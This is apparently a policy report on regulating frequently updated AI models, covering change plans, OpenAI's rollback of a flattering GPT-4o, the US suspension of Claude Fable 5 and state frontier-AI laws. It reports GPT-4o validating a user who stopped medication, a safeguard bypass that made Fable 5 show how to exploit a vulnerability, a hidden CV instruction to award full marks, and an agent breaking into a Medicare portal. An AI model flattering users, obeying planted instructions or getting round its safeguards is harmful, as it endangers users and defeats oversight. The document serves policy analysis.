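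The manufacturer must check whether each update affects anything that the type approval covers. A new music player probably won't, but new steering software might, and the manufacturer would have to ask the approval authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. As with the EU's Code of Practice, the company first judges for itself whether its change matters. But a vehicle authority can inspect the company's reasoning afterwards, and the company risks losing its certificate if its process is poor.

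The regulation also creates software identification numbers. Each number covers the software relevant to one set of rules. The number for steering, for example, is called R79SWIN because steering comes under UN Regulation No. 79. If the vehicle stores the number, an inspector can read it through the diagnostic port. The number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number may run slightly different software. The manufacturer therefore keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with data such as hashes to verify them. No AI provider in Abraham and Bucknall's Scorecard gave outsiders a comparable way to connect a model's answer to a published evaluation.

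If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't help when an update installs correctly but makes the car worse, and with an AI model that kind of problem is more likely.

### A change plan for the employment service

The employment service could submit a plan like this to its regulator. The numbers are illustrative.

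| Part of the plan | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The model scores written applications, and staff can read any application whatever its score. |
| Permitted changes | A newer snapshot from the same provider, a different host, or a clearer system prompt with the same criteria. |
| Changes that need new approval | A different cut-off, another provider, video interviews or automatic rejection. |
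| Test set | The 2,000 old applications, plus 500 others in two copies that differ only in the country of the diploma. The people who write the prompt never see the 500. |
| Pass marks for the 2,000 | The number scoring 70 or more changes by at most 30. At most 120 applications cross the cut-off in either direction. At most five answers lack a readable score, and staff read those applications themselves. |
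| Pass mark for the 500 pairs | The numbers of foreign-diploma and domestic-diploma copies scoring 70 or more differ by at most ten. |
| Rollback | The service repeats the tests every month. After a failure, it returns to the last version that passed within one working day, and staff read every application that has scored below 70 since the last passed test. |
| Notice to the regulator | Ten working days before a planned switch, with all test results, including failures. One working day after a rollback or the discovery of an unannounced change. |

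The service would have to use a fixed snapshot and compare each candidate version with both the one in use and the one the regulator first approved.

The November snapshot, which moved 80 applications below the cut-off and 30 above it, would fail. The total of 110 is within the limit of 120, but 50 fewer applicants would get a full reading, which exceeds the limit of 30. The service would stay on the old version and tell the provider why.

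The limit of 30 is a policy choice, and the size of the test set determines only how reliably the service can enforce it. A version whose true effect was exactly 30 would pass about half the time. If the service could repeat the test with fresh runs, such a version would pass at least once in three attempts almost 90% of the time. The plan should therefore include the FDA's rule on failures, so that the service can't repeat the test until the version passes.

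The test includes paired copies because the 2,000 old applications include too few foreign diplomas. The copies can't reproduce everything that might distinguish applicants who studied abroad, such as how they write in a second language. The pass mark for the pairs applies to the gap itself rather than to its change from the previous version, because otherwise a bias that persisted from model to model, like the one Facchini found, could pass every time.

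The rollback rule will be the hardest to keep. If the provider had retired the old version and no replacement passed, staff would have to read every application themselves, and the service bought the model because they couldn't do that. The service could reduce this risk by getting a second provider's model approved in advance. That would roughly double the cost of testing, which may be worth it for a service that has to keep running.

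### What carries over to a general-purpose model

A carmaker can check an update against each rule on steering, brakes and lights, but nobody could write a complete list of what people do with ChatGPT. A plan that allowed its provider to "improve reasoning" would permit almost any change. The FDA sees a similar difficulty with generative devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's warning that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

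A regulator can approve a change plan for a single use of the model. The employment service doesn't need to know how a new snapshot performs on unrelated tasks. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a language model that works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversation on the outside with a fixed protocol inside. UpDoc shows that a product can have a narrow purpose even if the model inside it doesn't, though its clearance doesn't prove that the FDA would accept a change plan for such a device. *Safe before sale* (2024), a discussion paper on applying the FDA's methods to foundation models, argues that an assessment must consider where people use a system and how competent they are, as well as the model and its data. The employment service knows its own staff and applicants much better than the provider does.

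Even a narrow use has open-ended inputs. The 2,000 old applications come from people who expected a human reader. A new applicant might hide an instruction in her CV telling the model to award 100 points, and testing on the old applications would not show how a new snapshot would respond. The service should therefore add recent applications and some attempts at manipulation to its test set every year.

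The service's plan would also contain less than a device maker's. A device maker can describe the data and methods it will use for retraining, and the FDA can object to them before training starts. The service learns about a new snapshot only after the provider has finished it, so it can only accept or reject it. Any fault the tests miss will go into use, and nobody at the service will have known to look for it.

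*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises two further problems with the FDA's ideas. The discussion paper doesn't explain how makers of generative devices should set their pass marks. Existing quality rules also require new checks after a design change, but a generative device may drift without a design change. The monthly tests deal with the second problem reasonably well. For the first, the service could have two staff members read the same applications independently and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on 100 out of 2,000, a limit of 30 looks strict but not absurd, though their agreement wouldn't show that either was fair.

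A plan for one use also doesn't cover uses that nobody has submitted for approval, such as cyberattacks. And if 100 employment services use the same snapshot, each has to test it separately, without knowing what the provider changed. The vehicle rules could help because they place duties on the company that makes the update. A regulator could require OpenAI to keep a register of versions, record the checks behind each update, and give all 100 services enough notice to run their own tests, even though it can't ask for a list of everything GPT-6.2 Astra might do.

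## Responding when a released version causes harm or alarm

The employment service's change plan sets out what it will do when its monthly tests fail. A regulator needs a similar plan for models that millions of people already use, because the first sign of trouble may be many complaints or a warning from another company. In April 2025 OpenAI voluntarily withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to cut off all users' access to Claude Fable 5 within hours.

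### Five responses, in order of force

The EU has the most explicit set of powers over general-purpose models, so it is a useful guide to the authority each response needs.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Authority in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Credible complaints or an odd test result | Article 91, on documents and information |
| Require a warning | A risk that users can reduce once they know about it | None by name, though a warning could count as mitigation |
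| Require a fix or rollback | A fault tied to this version, and a better version to move to | Articles 92 and 93, on evaluation and mitigation |
| Restrict access | A risk tied to certain users or functions, and a way to separate them from the rest | Article 93 |
| Suspend the model | Serious harm that could happen before a milder step took effect | Article 93 |

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that although the Act calls the measures "requests", a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He adds that the AI Office has few staff for this work.

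The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the provision, requires the Commission to evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU before it can request a mitigation measure, such as a fix. To restrict, withdraw or recall the model, the Commission need only consider the measure necessary and appropriate. Oddly, an office in a hurry could therefore find it procedurally easier to withdraw a model than to request a fix. A court would presumably still want stronger evidence for a withdrawal, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

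The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Both companies can now expect investigations over incidents disclosed in the summer, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). At that pace the Commission can establish what went wrong, but it is far too slow to stop a model that is doing harm today.

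### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failed update in unusual detail. In training, OpenAI rewards the model's answers using several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

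An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flatterer. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and training starts to favour flattery. The switch comes at about 29%. (OpenAI has not published how much each signal counted.)

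OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But such trials partly measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model, so this one was poorly suited to catching its flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the version because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

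OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By OpenAI's own description, the new version went beyond compliments and validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recounts a case from CNN in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening, and the model replied that it was proud of them. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and got affirmations that praised hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* People post the most striking conversations, so these examples don't show how common the problem was. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them had a dangerous exchange, that would be 50,000 people.

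By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the damage quickly, and on Monday it began moving users back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because switching too quickly could have caused new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

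OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also added tests for flattery, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes were sensible, but OpenAI could later drop them.

### What a regulator could have known

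| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI knew | What an outsider could know |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Good test results and some testers' unease | Nothing about this update |
| 24 to 26 April | Early usage data and feedback | Complaints, and release notes with little detail |
| 27 April | The model was not behaving as intended | More complaints |
| 28 and 29 April | The rollback was under way | OpenAI's first, short explanation |
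| 2 May | Its early findings on the cause | The changes in training and the testers' doubts |

A regulator without special access would have depended on the complaints, and OpenAI would have finished the rollback before most agencies could have written to it. Outside evidence about the cause was also unreliable. Fortune (2025) describes a hacker who said he had extracted the system prompt and compared it with the one used after the rollback to find what had caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as a stopgap, so a difference between the two could have been part of the repair. A regulator who relied on that comparison might have blamed the prompt and overlooked the role of training.

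Even a regulator with full access on 23 April would have seen mostly good numbers and a vague remark from a few testers. Blocking every update on that evidence would stop many harmless ones. A simpler check could have worked. A regulator could compare the behaviours that a provider rules out with the tests that can stop a launch, and ask about any behaviour without a test. OpenAI's published rules for its models had a section against flattery, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune. The regulator could make this comparison months before an update, without seeing the model.

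After the rollback, a regulator could still have required OpenAI to warn users. A person who stopped taking medication on 26 April might not have known on 30 April that OpenAI had withdrawn the version that praised the decision. Some US states now require developers to report incidents, but such a duty would have helped here only if it covered this kind of harm.

### How Washington stopped Fable 5

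Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to use in defending computer networks. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

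On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sent officials a report by its researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed one of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit one. At least five other companies also contacted officials. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios's source at the company, Anthropic was told in a call at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to do so, and that there was a national security threat, but was given no details.

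The Commerce Department's directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to cut off everyone to comply, because it could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in. All users worldwide lost access at about 10 p.m. Before restricting one group, a regulator should therefore find out whether the provider can distinguish that group from other users.

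Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the directive that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) says Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

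Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had produced only minor findings. Thousands of hours of testing, including by the US and British governments, had not found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

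Anthropic had a lot to gain from that comparison, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government had overreacted. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. More than 80 security leaders had signed by 14 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that defenders need such models to find and repair flaws before attackers do, and joked that Fable's safeguards were already excessive. According to Defense One (2026), they also asked for open rule-making and for enforcement that gives companies time to fix a problem.

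The government's best argument rests on Anthropic's own judgment that the model was too dangerous for general release without its full safeguards. If outsiders could easily remove those safeguards, the public version might be dangerous too, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out. But Amazon's report showed something much narrower than the removal of all safeguards. On the public evidence, the suspension looks disproportionate, though the government may have had evidence it did not publish.

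### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This speed helps in an emergency, but the law also has to cover what the government wants to stop.

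A customer of a hosted model sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving a foreigner this kind of access counts as releasing technology, since regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government would probably answer that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on a large number of the hosted model's answers. But under export law, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some dangerous answers could themselves be controlled technology, but he doubts that it would justify banning all foreign access.

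The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries but applied to all foreign nationals. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to repair the fault, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and what would end the restriction (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A government probably isn't ready to order a suspension if it can't answer those questions on the day the suspension begins.

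### What ended the suspension

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted partners (more than 100 American companies and federal agencies). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards. This order can make sense because the danger depends on who has the model as well as on what it will do for them. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

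Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting serious bypasses quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a common industry standard. These published commitments may not match what the government required. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* found it unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Other companies therefore couldn't tell what they would have to do in the same position.

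The repair weakens Anthropic's complaint a little. The company was right that it couldn't prevent every bypass, but it blocked this one in under three weeks. The repair also made routine coding harder for ordinary programmers, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often. Fable 5 came back with the same name but different safeguards, so a deployer that had tested it on 10 June needed to test it again in July.

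Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, also proposed grading bypasses on four criteria: how much ability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. The proposal does not yet include a method for combining the four. Suppose a government scored each criterion from 0 to 10 and added the scores. A simple, well-known bypass that adds almost nothing might score 1, 2, 9 and 8, while one that unlocks nearly everything but takes an expert months to use might score 9, 9, 1 and 1. Both total 20, although the government should worry much more about the second. A sensible scale would keep the total low whenever the added ability is small, and would probably have put Amazon's bypass near the bottom.

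### The two cases compared

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who detected the problem | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | Amazon's researchers |
| From full release to alarm | About two days | About two days |
| From alarm to removal | About two days | About one day |
| Evidence | Conversations with real users | A report on one bypass |
| Who decided | The provider | The US government |
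| What users had instead | The previous GPT-4o | Older Claude models, for 18 days |

Both responses were fast, but they rested on different kinds of evidence. Anyone could read GPT-4o's harmful answers. With Fable 5, nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the bypass, so the government acted on what might happen. That can be justified, but a regulator should at least check, as testers do before a release, whether public models already give attackers the same help. The check would probably take a day or two. If weaker models also give that help, the regulator can ask for a fix and leave the model running while it is made.

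The disruption to users also differed. People who used ChatGPT kept a working service throughout. Fable 5's business customers had to find every program that called the model, redirect it, and check whether the substitute needed a new review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An employment service that had switched to Fable 5 on its first day would have lost its model on a Friday night. If its software had automatically moved to Claude Opus 4.8, it would have kept producing scores from a model the service might never have approved. Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily. Suspending a model after a year of use would be far more disruptive.

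The suspension also affected foreign governments. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5, and French politicians called for Europe to have AI that no foreign government could switch off. In the United States, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the country now had a licensing system in practice. Less than two weeks later, the White House asked for GPT-5.6 to be held back.

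### Why going back has a price

A rollback removes everything that came with an update. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, users also lost that version's newer data and memory changes. A rollback can also bring back old faults, such as GPT-6 Sol's image bug. Rolling back is therefore safest when the previous version is recent and has no serious faults.

People also come to depend on a version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users had built their working routines around the old model, and others had grown attached to its manner. After users protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within about a day to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. Customers who used GPT-4o through the API kept access throughout. No regulator was involved in this commercial decision, but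 an official order to remove a model could upset people in the same way.

Popularity is a poor guide to safety, though. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less prone to flattery than GPT-4o, so some of the protesters may have wanted back the flattery that a regulator would want to reduce. Even so, removing such a model overnight could distress people who had relied on it for company. Unless the danger is immediate, a regulator should allow time for users to be notified and a period in which they can use both versions.

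Providers must also keep the old version ready to run, which takes up computing capacity. A regulator could require them to do so for, say, 30 days after each update. This would have been long enough for GPT-4o, since OpenAI needed the old version within four days. It would have done little for Fable 5, a new model with no earlier version to restore. The nearest substitute, Opus 4.8, was less capable and could behave differently.

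### Copies that nobody can call back

Rolling back or suspending a hosted model works because every request passes through machines that the provider or its hosts control. The R Street Institute objects that export controls need a physical point where officials can track goods, and that software has none. This objection applies more to weights that anyone can download than to a hosted model such as Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off worldwide in an evening.

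If GPT-4o had been an open model, OpenAI couldn't have rolled it back, as Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out at the time. The company could have published a warning and a corrected version, and asked hosting companies to remove the faulty one. But each person with a copy would have decided whether to replace it, and some would never have heard of the problem. EU product law distinguishes *withdrawal*, which stops further supply, from *recall*, which gets back or disables what people already have. A regulator can order the large download sites to withdraw open weights, but it can't enforce a recall against unknown people with private copies.

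Suspending a hosted model does less to stop attackers if an open model can find the same security weaknesses. Attackers can switch to the open model, while law-abiding defenders lose the better tool. A suspension makes more sense if the hosted model is well ahead of every open one, but it still only delays attackers until the open models catch up. Officials could use the delay to help hospitals and other likely targets repair the weaknesses the hosted model can find.

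Open weights are hard to recall, which has an advantage for deployers. If the employment service ran a downloaded model on its own machines, neither OpenAI nor a foreign government could take the model away overnight. But the service would have to watch for warnings itself, and nobody else could repair the model for it. Its regulator should keep a list of the services that run such models, with the exact version each one uses, so that the regulator can at least reach them when somebody finds a fault.

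## Regulating the company or the use instead of each model

To test, approve or recall a model, a regulator must decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and providers change their models many times a year. A government can avoid part of this problem by placing duties on the company that develops the models or the organisation that uses them. For example, an employer's duty not to discriminate stays the same whichever version of a model scores job applications.

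### Duties that outlast a version

OpenAI trained all four of the models it released in September 2026, and presumably much the same people decided when each was ready. Some faults come from a company's practices and can affect more than one model. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the flattery in GPT-4o could have recurred in the next model.

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare banks with drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can hardly make it more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A hosted model is much more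 like a bank's product, which is offered continuously and can turn from safe to risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail.

A law that regulates models one at a time would miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might also own a capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

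The paper also proposes rules that don't depend on what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or offering. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. It would also have to publish up-to-date documents setting out rules of behaviour for all its public models, but could choose which models each document covered.

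Spending is also a broader trigger than training compute. The sample text would cover a company that spent $3 billion a year on twenty models of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, even though none of them would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American laws typically use. And an ordinary official can check accounts more easily than training compute, because measuring compute requires deciding whether to count failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

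### What a company rule can miss

The spending trigger is also hard to define. If a company uses the same chips to train models at night and serve customers by day, its accountants must decide how much of the cost is research. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect few borderline cases because they count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the trigger, but banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and a famous AI developer would struggle to hide the split.

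Deciding which changes a company must disclose between reports is harder. The provider that made its model kinder in conversation would not have expected a substantial gain or a severe harm, so it would have disclosed nothing, and the employment service's scores would still have fallen. The proposal avoids arguments about where one model ends and the next begins, but someone still has to judge which changes matter.

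Smaller developers are the largest gap. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and write that they "do not have any very good answer". They do argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, because new kinds of risk will probably appear there first. That seems right, but it makes company regulation one part of a system, as they themselves intend. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which their rule would cover.)

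A company can also follow its procedures and still release a bad version. If a regulator checks only whether the company kept its commitments, the company has a reason to commit to less. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

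### What California's SB 53 requires

California's main law on frontier AI combines the two approaches. Whether the law applies depends on the size of a model, but many of the duties fall on the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this combination a sensible intermediate step. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to stay below the revenue threshold by splitting itself up.

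California's law may reach few developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three models above the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, one from OpenAI and two from xAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, where EU model rules apply but California's don't. Epoch's figures are estimates, and some companies keep their training compute secret, so the number above the threshold could be higher.

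Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify models that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they use, and how they protect unreleased weights. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a "material modification", publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define that term.

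The duty most relevant to version changes is the transparency report. A frontier developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Every report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The report need not include a snapshot identifier, so an inspector may be unable to match even a fully compliant report to a deployer's log.

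SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" either, but requires the company's framework to describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. This requirement has some force because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it also rewards vagueness. A company would not have to publish a report for the kinder snapshot if it had promised one only after a significant rise in catastrophic risk, rather than after any change to the weights. It would also be much harder to catch the company breaking the vaguer promise.

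Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury after a loss of control. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so a similar break-in would probably not be reportable in California unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. Unfair scores at an employment service would be even less likely to qualify.

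The rule on internal use is closest to the Carnegie proposal because it requires reports at regular intervals, regardless of version names. A large developer sends the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Three months is slightly less than METR's latest doubling time, so a yearly summary would be a poor substitute. The summaries are confidential, which may make companies more candid but prevents outsiders from judging the summaries.

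SB 53 also protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel. But the new protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who happened to find a hidden fault would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. According to a California Legislature analysis, contractors were among those who lost protection. They may include the outside experts who test a model just before release.

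The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the 3% maximum in the EU's AI Act would be $600 million. Publicity may therefore deter such a company more than the fine. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish its basic report but faces no penalty under that provision if it doesn't.

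### From trust to verification

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues warn that early choices will shape the system for years, especially which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials sort incident reports. They also urge California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

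These priorities are sensible, but checking is so far the weaker of the two. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. A July 2025 version did require it, but legislators removed that provision, according to CSIS. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two later laws, one creating a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and the other a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Skilled people are also scarce in both companies and government. One of the Carnegie study's writers now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

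California's rules may change soon. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to recommend whether to require independent verification and auditors based inside companies. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers have since proposed such auditors. On 7 December legislators also introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which goes much further and shows that rules aimed at companies can be strict. Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that SB 27 would limit the share of computing that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and could cap the growth of capabilities. He supports both bills but expects very good objections to SB 27.

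### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument is stronger for disclosing a company's framework, which covers whatever the company develops next, than for disclosing a report on one version.

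New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. CSIS notes that it shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and leaves out whistleblower protection. For models that change between versions, the most useful difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this office can make rules, so it could perhaps specify, without new legislation, which modifications need a report. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and is used to monitoring a company over many years.

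Illinois's law, SB 315, requires developers to use third-party evaluators, a requirement that California and New York dropped. It also places duties on the evaluators. Its deadlines for reporting incidents match California's.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments, which companies made by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors a month before the deadline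 for setting out what the auditors should check, and without those standards it would be hard to fault a company for choosing a lenient auditor.

Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force. Their other provisions differ.

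| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the main duties attach to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | The company for the framework and internal use, and each release for the transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | The company and each release, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | The company, with separate duties for its evaluators |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company |
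| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposal | The model, through evaluations and blocking, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposal | The release, which would need prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The company, through resident government evaluators and liability for a model's unintended actions, with a power to block models |

The MONITOR Act would give the government the most control over a particular release, but its effect depends on whether pointing an alias at a new snapshot counts as a release. Approvals could quickly pile up if it does, but otherwise a provider could make large changes behind an approved name. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could follow such changes from inside the company, but most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, a long time at the current pace.

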